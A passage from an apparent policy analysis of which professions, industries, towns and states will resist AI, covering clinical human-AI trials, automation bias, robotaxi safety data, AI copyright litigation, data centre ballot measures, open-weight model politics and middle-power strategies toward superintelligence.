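Other trials compare the professional, the AI and the two together. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 (a 2023 model) plus the usual reference tools, or the usual tools alone. Doctors without the model scored a median of 74% on difficult written cases, and doctors with it scored 76%. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors who had the model mostly didn't benefit from it, perhaps because they treated it like a search engine or stuck to their first idea.

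In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when the human was better alone and worsened results when the AI was. As models improve, AI should be better alone at more tasks, and requiring a human on those tasks tends to add errors.

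Tests on written cases overstate how well AI would do with patients, because someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 members of the British public worked through medical scenarios. Models given the full scenario identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models in conversation did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Participants often left out important details. A nurse who knows what to ask may therefore still add a great deal, even when the model has more medical knowledge.

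Results from real clinics are more favorable to combining clinicians with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose software checked their notes and warned them of likely mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The clinicians made decisions first and the AI reviewed them, the reverse of the order that most human-decision requirements are meant for. OpenAI collaborated on the study and supplied the model, which is a reason to replicate it.

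Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI picked out the scans that needed a second reader. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Later results showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. Because a radiologist still looked at every scan, a law requiring one human reader would fit these findings, but requiring a second would mostly protect radiologists' work.

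The three clinical comparisons (Nairobi, MASAI and the bill's 2023 study) show that a carefully designed combination of human and AI can beat a human alone. None of them included an AI acting alone on real patients, so they can't show whether the human was necessary.

### When the approval becomes a signature

Rules that require a human to make the decision depend on people checking the AI's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

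Outside the laboratory, people assigned to check a program's decisions may not look at them at all. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. State rules expected a doctor to review such refusals, and formally a doctor had. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment. The program was simpler than modern AI, but reviewers have the same incentive to skip the review wherever an employer sets the number of approvals per hour.

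AB 1979 and SB 947 leave this problem largely unsolved. Neither sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, or requires employers to insert known errors to test whether reviewers catch them. SB 574 is stronger in one respect, because anyone can look up a citation and find out whether the lawyer checked it.

### Robotaxis against human drivers

Road traffic is the best place to test a rule that humans must make the decisions, because crashes can be counted and driverless cars are already on the road. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, but an analysis with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, also found 92% fewer claims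 for bodily injury.

Kusano and colleagues studied too few miles to compare deaths. At the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over that distance. The figures also cover one company's cars on city streets, so they are weak evidence about a 36-tonne lorry on a motorway at night. Still, requiring a human driver in robotaxis like Waymo's would very probably cause injuries. For lorries, nobody outside the companies has comparable data, and a temporary requirement tied to a mileage target would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

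A human supervisor in the vehicle may not help much either, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show on a phone.

### The professions' reply

Professions have three main answers to this evidence. The best is that professionals are accountable for their mistakes. A patient can complain to a board about a nurse, and the board can revoke the nurse's licence. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which ChatGPT had made up 21 of 23 quotations from case law. But when an AI system makes a mistake, the developer, the hospital and the software vendor can each blame one of the others.

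But a named human can also take the blame for decisions that other people made. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the Arizona case, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and prosecutors did not charge Uber. If a hospital sets an impossible caseload and the nurse misses an error, disciplining the nurse doesn't make the next patient safer. Making the hospital or developer liable for the result would give whoever can fix the problem a reason to do so, with or without a human reviewer.

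The professions' second argument is that AI can do very well on average but fail badly on rare cases, and the average won't reveal those failures. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which any trained driver knows not to do. The argument is sound, but it is a better reason to send unusual cases to a human than to require a human signature on everything, because a reviewer who has just approved 500 routine cases is less likely to notice an unusual one.

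Professionals also need practice to be useful in an emergency. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of examinations done without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and a heavier workload might explain some of the decline. If the finding holds up, it is a reason to reserve some cases for professionals to handle without AI, which no California law requires.

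The third argument, liability, is mostly about timing, because courts and insurers know how to handle a negligent doctor but not yet how to handle harm caused by a model's errors. Until they do, requiring a human to make the decision is a reasonable stopgap, provided the requirement has an end date. None of the California laws that require a human to hold a post or take part in a decision has an end date in its published rules.

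The safety case is strongest where the professional gathers information the AI lacks, and where the law makes the check observable. It is weakest where a person approves a finished answer from a system more accurate than they are, but AB 1979 uses the same wording for both situations.

### Who will win rules next

Nurses are the most likely to win again. They are licensed and unionised, the public trusts them, and their employers cannot move hospitals to another state. There is perhaps a 75% chance that another state will pass a nurse-backed law like AB 1979 by the end of 2028. Massachusetts is one candidate, because the head of its labour federation has already urged the state to follow California. Therapists should do about as well, because lawmakers can point to suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

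Teachers will probably get more laws that reserve their posts for humans, since these laws cost little while schools have few plans to replace teachers. When a school district wants larger classes with AI tutors, unions will need limits on class size, which will be harder to win because they cost money. The unions' record of unanimous votes is weak evidence that they would win those limits.

Lawyers will keep control of the courtroom but lose routine work outside it. SB 574 binds lawyers, and a tenant can ask a chatbot to explain a lease without hiring one. Customer service workers have a weak union presence in many firms, but callers who hate being stuck with a machine are a powerful ally. Rules like AB 1609 could therefore spread faster than the workers' bargaining power would suggest. Actors will depend on each new contract, and some will sue over the use of their work.

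Lorry drivers will probably not win a lasting requirement for a human in the cab, but they could delay driverless freight for years in states where their unions are strong. Dockworkers will probably keep what they have won until their contract ends in 2030. By then, the gap between their ports and automated ones abroad may have grown.

Translators and junior programmers are likely to win little protection. Translators have some because a 2024 federal health rule, meant to protect patients with limited English, required a qualified human to review machine translations of critical texts. Programmers might also benefit indirectly if regulators required human review of code in aircraft or medical devices, though that would help experienced engineers more than beginners.

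Several events would count against this forecast:

- A large union of programmers or translators wins a binding limit on AI before the end of 2028. Organisation would then matter less as a starting condition than the forecast assumes, since severe losses could create it.
- California or another large state requires a human in driverless lorries, and the rule survives for two years while neighbouring states allow them to run empty.
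- Hospitals get a law like AB 1979 repealed, or regulators license an AI system to practise in a field that nurses or doctors now control. A licence would then be a weaker barrier than it looks.
- Doctors' associations start sponsoring strict human-decision requirements. This would suggest that practice owners no longer expect to share in the gains.

SB 951 may provide the first public evidence of which groups are losing jobs to AI. Under it, California will publish quarterly summaries, by occupation, of the layoffs that employers attribute to AI. These summaries should be available before most of those groups have organised.

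## Which industries and localities will resist?

Companies and towns can usually profit from AI in ways that a nurse or a translator cannot. A publisher can sell its archive to an AI company, an outsourcing firm can use AI to cut its wage bill, and a town can tax a data centre. Most therefore have more reason to bargain over AI than to stop it. The main exceptions are companies that compete directly with an AI product, companies whose customers can go straight to a chatbot, and towns that don't believe developers' promises.

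### Copyright owners want to be paid

Authors, publishers, illustrators and record companies can lose from generative AI in two ways. Developers train models on their work without paying, and the models' output competes with it. Copyright deals mainly with the first loss, because it restricts copying, not competition. If a court made a company remove one crime novelist's books from its training data, the model could still write crime novels, and the novelist's sales would hardly change. Most copyright owners would therefore gain more from a fee than from a ban on training with their work.

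Record companies have already used lawsuits to get licensing deals with AI companies. Universal Music sued the song generator Udio in 2024, then settled in October 2025 and agreed to license its music for a new service. Warner Music made deals with Udio and its rival Suno a month later.

How much copyright owners can charge depends on "fair use", the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026) describes how judges applied this test to Anthropic and Meta in 2025.

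Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. A judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, which implies around 500,000 books. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so in theory a jury could have awarded as much as $75 billion. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

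The settlement pays compensation for piracy but sets no fee for future training. Under the same ruling, a company can buy a second-hand book, scan it and train on it without paying the author.

Meta won its case too, although it had turned to pirate libraries after struggling to license books. It won largely because the 13 authors suing it gave no meaningful evidence that its model would flood the market with competing books. The judge wrote that authors with better evidence would often win.

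A copyright owner won the first federal appeal on AI training. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. After Thomson Reuters refused to license its legal research service, Westlaw, ROSS trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, whose writers had copied thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of the points of law in each case). In September 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Judge Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use. ROSS had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and hoped to compete directly with it.

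The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks the ruling should worry companies that make generative AI (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling may not apply to chatbots. ROSS's system generated no new text, and before the decision Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are less creative than most works in the other lawsuits and that ROSS competed more directly with the copyright owner.

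Thomson Reuters sued ROSS to block a rival rather than to negotiate a fee. It trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes and had little reason to help a competitor. ROSS closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Copyright owners that sell a product AI could replace are more likely to refuse a licence than those that only sell content.

The combined suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to a later Authors Alliance post, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The New York Times, one of the plaintiffs, has asked the court to order that models trained on its articles be destroyed. But it licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training in 2025, so it is probably using the demand to negotiate a payment.

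### Would disclosing training data make AI safer?

Copyright owners can't charge for a use they don't know about, so their main demand of legislators is disclosure. California's AB 412 would have let them ask a developer whether it had trained a model on their registered works. The developer would have had 30 days to search its data for the works, including cropped or altered copies, and send the owner a list. It would have owed the owner at least $1,000 for each day it was late. The bill's author agreed to let developers avoid a lawsuit by complying within 30 days of a warning.

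The bill's sponsors were the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and associations of voice actors and concept artists. They weren't trying to stop training. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill's author, said at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that the bill did "not say whether or how models can be trained". The concept artists argued that finding a work in a dataset would give both sides a chance to make a deal.

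The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill. Mullin (2026), in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, called compliance practically impossible. Techdirt's *ab 412*, which has the fuller text, explains that the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works to check against, and predicts that the bill would lock in the power of the largest AI companies. In a letter to the legislature, Alajaji (2026) added that federal law may override the bill and that copyright owners can already sue. The committee replied that many artists can't afford to sue.

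A search system costs a start-up a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large company. But Chamber of Progress, a lobby group backed by OpenAI and Apple, also fought the bill, AB 412, and claimed that it would cost California at least $381 million in revenue, according to Claims Journal's *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats*. Large companies would hardly have resisted a law they expected to entrench them. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in 2025, but the Senate's appropriations committee shelved it in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*.

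AB 412 would have done little for safety. A regulator assessing a model needs to know whether its training data included instructions for growing viruses or the answers to its safety tests. The bill would have let an illustrator find out whether the data included her drawings, but it would have given the regulator none of the information it needs. It also exempted models trained only on licensed or freely available data, even though such models can be just as dangerous.

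The search tools might have been more useful than the answers. A developer that can find a cropped drawing among billions of files can also look for virology papers or leaked test questions. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, which they could search because it was public. A disclosure rule written for safety would give independent auditors similar access to private datasets and cover hazardous material regardless of who owned it. Copyright owners would gain little from such a rule, so they are unlikely to lobby for it.

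### Why most threatened companies adopt AI

Suppose an outsourcing firm earns $10 million a year answering a bank's calls and spends $8 million on staff, for a profit of $2 million. With AI, it could halve its staff, pay $500,000 for software and cut its price to $7 million. Its profit would rise to $2.5 million, while the laid-off workers would lose their income. If the firm refused to switch, the bank could hire a competitor that had. In 2025 Cognizant, a large outsourcing company, announced that it would give Anthropic's Claude to up to 350,000 employees.

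This only works while the firm keeps its customers. If the bank buys the software itself, the outsourcing firm will earn nothing. Chegg, which sold homework help to students, lost business this way. In May 2023 its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing customer growth, and Chegg's shares lost nearly half their value in a day. Chegg had already announced a study assistant built on GPT-4, but students could ask a chatbot directly, often for free. In February 2025 Chegg sued Google, claiming that the AI summaries above search results used its content and kept visitors away. Later that year it cut 45% of its staff.

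Publishers have put more effort into lobbying. The News/Media Alliance, a US trade body, ran advertisements in 2025 urging the federal government to make AI companies pay for content. In Europe, publishers complained to the competition authorities about Google's AI summaries, and the European Commission opened an investigation that December. Publishers want payment and the right to refuse AI summaries without disappearing from search results.

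It is less clear how hard staffing and outsourcing companies lobby, and their interests are mixed. A staffing agency loses fees when its clients need fewer temporary workers, but if it uses AI to screen applicants, rules on automated hiring would raise its costs. A call-centre company with offices in Manila can't easily join forces with American unions. The Communications Workers of America, for example, supports the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that would let callers ask for a human in the United States.

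Software companies can block rivals without help from legislators because they control access to their customers' data. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of its messaging service Slack to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk for their AI tools. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon's site. Both Salesforce and Amazon cited security, but both also sell their own AI. The security risks are real, since an agent that can read messages or place orders can also leak or misuse them. But a company that cared only about security could set a standard that every agent, including its own, had to meet.

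### AI developers and the rules their rivals would face

An AI developer gains from AI in general but can lose from a particular rule. Suppose every developer has to spend $5 million on safety tests. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million. The large company might accept the tests because they would leave it with fewer competitors.

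The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish them, so anyone can run a model cheaply, study it and alter it. This puts downward pressure on the prices of closed models. But users can also remove safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. A rule that developers must be able to shut down every copy of their models would be easy for closed developers to follow but would make open release impossible.

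California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and to be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Meta, which then published its models' weights, opposed the bill partly because a developer might be liable for what other people did with a published model. Anthropic, which sells closed models, concluded after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. But OpenAI also sold closed models and opposed the bill, so a company's business model doesn't fully predict its position.

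OpenAI was more willing to restrict a foreign competitor. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best at a far lower price. Two months later OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-controlled, and proposed banning Chinese models that threatened privacy or security in the United States and allied countries. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had built its AI strategy on open models.

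Meta's position on open release has changed along with its plans. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open release was safer and noted that Meta didn't make its money selling access to models. A year later, as Meta set out to build much more powerful models, he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. The danger of an irreversible release is the same whichever company points it out. But closed developers have a reason to exaggerate it and open-weight developers to play it down, so regulators need tests run independently of both.

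### Towns against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 21 of the votes on these measures were in Ohio, where four communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts and five banned all data centres. A community in Wisconsin will now vote on any development that costs over $450 million. Other measures were weaker, and some in Illinois were only advisory.

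Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77% of voters overall rejected data centre development. That figure doesn't represent the country, because more than half of the measures they voted on came from citizens' initiatives, and people tend to organise where a project has already angered them. But opposition extends well beyond those towns. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

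Residents complain about electricity bills, water use, noise, air pollution and the land that data centres take up. Many also resent having no say. Most of these complaints would apply equally to data centres used for other purposes, such as streaming films. Mahoney traces much of the movement against data centres to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from one built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

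Towns can tax data centres, so a good enough offer should win many of them over. A coalition of AI companies, investors and unions found in its own poll that 67% of Ohioans viewed data centres unfavourably and 18% favourably. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), the coalition says opinion flipped when data centres pledged to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue.

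The poll measured what people think of the pledges, but they may not believe the same pledges from a real developer. This is the commitment problem again, because a town can refuse a data centre before construction but has little leverage once it is running. An enforceable contract would help. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator required large new data centres in one power company's area to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This makes other customers less likely to pay for power lines that a data centre never uses.

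State politicians have followed the voters. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who used to promote data centres, halted new approvals in August 2026 and said the companies had "dug their own grave". Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 but tightened the rules a year later. At least 11 states considered pauses in spring 2026, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it while conceding that a moratorium would be "appropriate", as MultiState reports. Mills had wanted an exception for a project with strong local support at a former paper mill.

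### The building trades on the other side

Unions disagree about data centres because their members do different work. Electricians can earn good money for years building them, while office workers may lose their jobs to the models that run there. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes a growing split between blue-collar and white-collar workers.

Five construction unions, including the electricians and the plumbers, joined the American Infrastructure Alliance, the coalition that commissioned the Ohio poll. Its other backers include OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment company Blackstone. The coalition plans campaigns in seven states, and Nichols reports that it will offer to help write standards for data centres, hoping to head off moratoriums. Meta has separately started a training programme with the building trades (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta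 partners with North America’s Building Trades Unions*). Contractors have the same interest as the unions, and *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* (Thibault, 2026) reports their objections to New York's moratorium.

Some on the left want the unions to turn against data centres. Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), an essay by Stephen Lerner, presents this as a choice the whole labour movement must make now. The building trades are unlikely to agree while data centres provide them with work. They could instead demand more from AI companies in return for their support, since a developer facing hostile voters needs local allies. If developers switched to non-union contractors, the unions would have much less reason to defend them.

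### Do construction limits slow dangerous AI or move it?

The votes of November 2026 will probably move data centres more than they reduce the number built. The United States has about 19,500 municipal governments, and a developer that loses in one can try another. Bans that apply only above a certain size also leave room to train capable models. With cooling included, each of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site just under a 25-megawatt limit could hold about 18,000. The California committee cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips. Those chips were an older type, roughly a third as fast as the H100. Such a site could therefore train a model like GPT-4 in less time than OpenAI took, although the largest models of 2026 need far more power.

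State freezes matter more, especially in Texas, which has attracted many of the largest projects. If several big states stopped approvals together, developers would have to wait for power and permits elsewhere, which could delay new capacity by months or longer. A shortage of computing power might slow the most dangerous work, but companies could protect that work and ration everything else. For example, a company that uses 40% of its chips to develop new models and 60% to serve customers could reverse those shares, giving it 50% more computing power for development without building anything.

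Only a national limit would be hard to avoid within the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading any data centre that develops or runs AI at scale. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a matching House bill in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Slowing AI is an explicit aim of this proposal (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

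The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions. The government would have to approve AI products before release, AI could not displace workers, and the wealth it created would have to reach the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, nearby communities could veto them, and the construction jobs would have to be union jobs. Each condition appeals to a different group, but meeting all of them would be so hard that the pause could become permanent. Construction unions would also be giving up work they have now for a promise of better work later, and that promise hasn't won them over.

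Sanders's bill also addresses companies that might move abroad, by banning exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws. This would make it much harder to build the same data centres in, say, the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI and its partners are already building a large one. It would not stop China from using chips it makes itself. The bill's findings quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined. A moratorium on American construction alone would slow the companies that US regulators can inspect and help competitors outside their jurisdiction.

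Data centre limits are a poor substitute for frontier safety rules because they restrict a hospital's diagnostic software and a model that can design viruses in the same way. They could still help if AI companies accepted safety rules in return for permission to build.

### What each group will probably ask for

| Group | Main demand | What would probably end its opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Large publishers and record companies | Payment | Licences with regular fees |
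| Individual authors and artists | Payment and consent | A collective licence that pays them without a lawsuit, though some will refuse any deal |
| Owners with a competing AI product | Prohibition of copying by rivals | Very little while the rivalry lasts |
| Outsourcing and staffing companies | Freedom to use AI | They mostly don't oppose it |
| Companies like Chegg | Payment, through the courts | A share of revenue from AI answers, if it comes in time |
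| Closed-model developers | Limits on open-weight and foreign rivals | Rules that bind those rivals equally |
| Open-weight developers | Exemption or delay | Rules that apply only above a tested level of danger |
| Towns near proposed data centres | Local prohibition | Enforceable limits on bills, noise and water use, and a vote |
| Construction unions | Faster building | They would turn against developers that hired non-union labour |

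Copyright owners are the easiest to satisfy. There is perhaps an 80% chance that at least one major plaintiff against OpenAI settles for a licence or payment by the end of 2028, because each side risks a very expensive loss. A disclosure law like AB 412 has about an even chance of passing in at least one state by then. Once the largest owners have licences, they will have less reason to lobby for everyone else, and individual artists may have to campaign alone.

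Towns will be harder to win over, because many residents now distrust the companies as well as the terms they offer. More local bans are almost certain in 2027. Statewide freezes will probably turn into permits with conditions on power and water, since governors also want tax revenue and construction jobs. The federal moratorium has less than a 5% chance of becoming law by the end of 2028. If electricity bills kept rising after developers had agreed to pay their full costs, even towns that had been well compensated might demand bans again.

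## Which states and governments have reason to fear advanced AI?

Towns and professions can ask a government to protect them from AI, but governments may also have reason to fear it. Other states may get ahead in AI, leaving a country poorer and easier to coerce, or AI may weaken a government's power at home. These fears can favor opposite policies. A president worried about a foreign rival has reason to speed up AI, even while expecting it to anger voters.

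### Countries that depend on someone else's models

In June 2026 many governments found out how much they depend on decisions made in Washington. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

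The order alarmed middle powers, countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada that have economic or diplomatic weight but are not superpowers. They can't easily spend enough to end their dependence. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The European Union is offering up to €10 billion of public money for large AI computing centres and hopes to attract €20 billion from investors. Gideon Rachman writes in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent.

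How much a country is hurt by losing access to American AI depends on what it can use instead. Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by the speed of AI progress and by the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a hospital that loses access to an American model can switch to a free Chinese one and lose little. If the gap is large and progress is fast, the United States will have the means and motive to ration access. Near-frontier Chinese models were available at very low cost in 2026, so the June order did limited harm, but it showed other countries that they could lose access.

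Economies that export office services face a more direct loss. The Philippines earned about $38 billion from outsourcing in 2024, roughly 8% of its economic output, and the industry employed about 1.8 million people. If an American bank replaces its Manila call centre with AI, the Philippine government can't forbid the switch or tax savings made in the United States. Banning AI in its own call centres would only drive customers away sooner. The government may still lose political support, because the workers laid off will mostly be urban voters with some education. India has more bargaining power, since AI companies want its enormous home market as well as its engineers.

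Access to a market is the most familiar source of leverage. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company built it. Such a rule works as long as the market is worth more to the developer than complying costs. A company that earns $10 billion a year in Europe would spend $1 billion to comply, but it would probably leave if complying meant delaying its releases worldwide at a cost of $12 billion. Brookings accepts that Europe has changed the behaviour of American technology companies this way, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". Market rules also do little to constrain models that developers keep for internal use, and the most dangerous systems may start that way.

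Governments can also use their own purchasing to steer AI. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea jointly buy AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical systems, where it matters who controls the supplier. This would protect domestic industry as well as patients and passengers. But Brookings estimates that a credible effort needs several hundred billion dollars and that existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. Joint purchasing would also not end dependence on foreign suppliers. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia.

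### Does a place in the supply chain give a country leverage?

Some middle powers make things that AI developers can't do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In theory, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold those machines if the United States withheld its AI models. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) thinks such positions can give a country far more leverage than it usually has in diplomacy.

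Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, tested this idea by interviewing former senior American and Dutch officials about a dispute from 2022 to 2024, when Washington pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from selling China a somewhat older type of machine. The two governments made a deal in January 2023, and the Dutch introduced controls that June, but ASML kept shipping under licence. China's share of ASML's sales doubled in a year, from 14% to 29%.

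The interviews suggest that the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences after the Americans objected to the volume of shipments. The Dutch may therefore have resisted the United States less than it appears. The United States could also have imposed its own rules on ASML from the start, because the machines contain American technology. The former US officials mostly said that it held back because the Biden administration wanted to keep its allies, and none cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

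Dylan concludes that a supply chain position gives a country real influence only if the superpower can't easily replace the product, losing it would hurt the superpower more than the country that makes it, and that country can survive retaliation for long enough to matter. The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition. ASML's light sources come from San Diego, and the United States could cut them off in response to a Dutch embargo, which would probably wreck the company.

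The Dutch never threatened to cut off American chipmakers. The case shows only that Washington didn't take the possibility seriously, which is weaker evidence than a failed threat would be. But the officials were describing an administration that disliked coercing its friends. A less patient administration would leave middle powers with less leverage than Dylan found.

Several countries might do better by acting together. *The Future's Not Set* describes a proposal by Judith Dada to combine Dutch chip machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Retaliating against seven countries would hurt the United States more than retaliating against one. But the United States could offer South Korea guaranteed access to the best models in return for continuing to sell memory chips, and the other six countries would have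 no good way to stop South Korea from accepting.

The United States and China are already competing for members for their AI initiatives. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, while China launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Brookings describes a draft US letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling partners they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody has confirmed that the State Department sent it. If this condition becomes policy, countries could lose American favour by joining even a coalition that has nothing to do with China.

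### Plans to restrain superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. A country with no chance of building it first has an obvious reason to want nobody to build it. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warns that middle powers in a weak position in an AI-driven economy may try to slow AI progress for this reason.

In one plan proposed by campaigners, middle powers would sign a treaty that bans dangerous AI research and lets members verify that nobody is doing it. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would just about qualify. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse to import their AI services. If an outsider came closer to superintelligence, members would jointly impose sanctions, then complete economic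 isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right to defend themselves by force.

The two thresholds are meant to delay burdensome obligations until the coalition is large, because an embargo by a few early members would hurt only themselves. As the coalition grew, states would lose less by joining and more by staying out, until even a superpower might prefer to join rather than face the others alone.

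The United States would have strong reason to break up such a coalition early. Brookings expects even a modest joint purchasing programme to provoke threats over chips, cloud contracts and military protection. Most middle powers rely on American protection, so the countries with the best technology to withhold would often be the most reluctant to withhold it. The plan's supporters concede that an embargo may fail if a superpower believes it is close to total victory, which is when the plan would matter most.

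Some safety advocates would therefore start with the superpowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence and be the first members of its governing council. Each would use its own intelligence services, as well as the treaty's inspectors, to check the other's compliance. Such an agreement would be far easier to enforce, but both governments would have to want it, and middle powers would have to trust a council on which they might have no seat.

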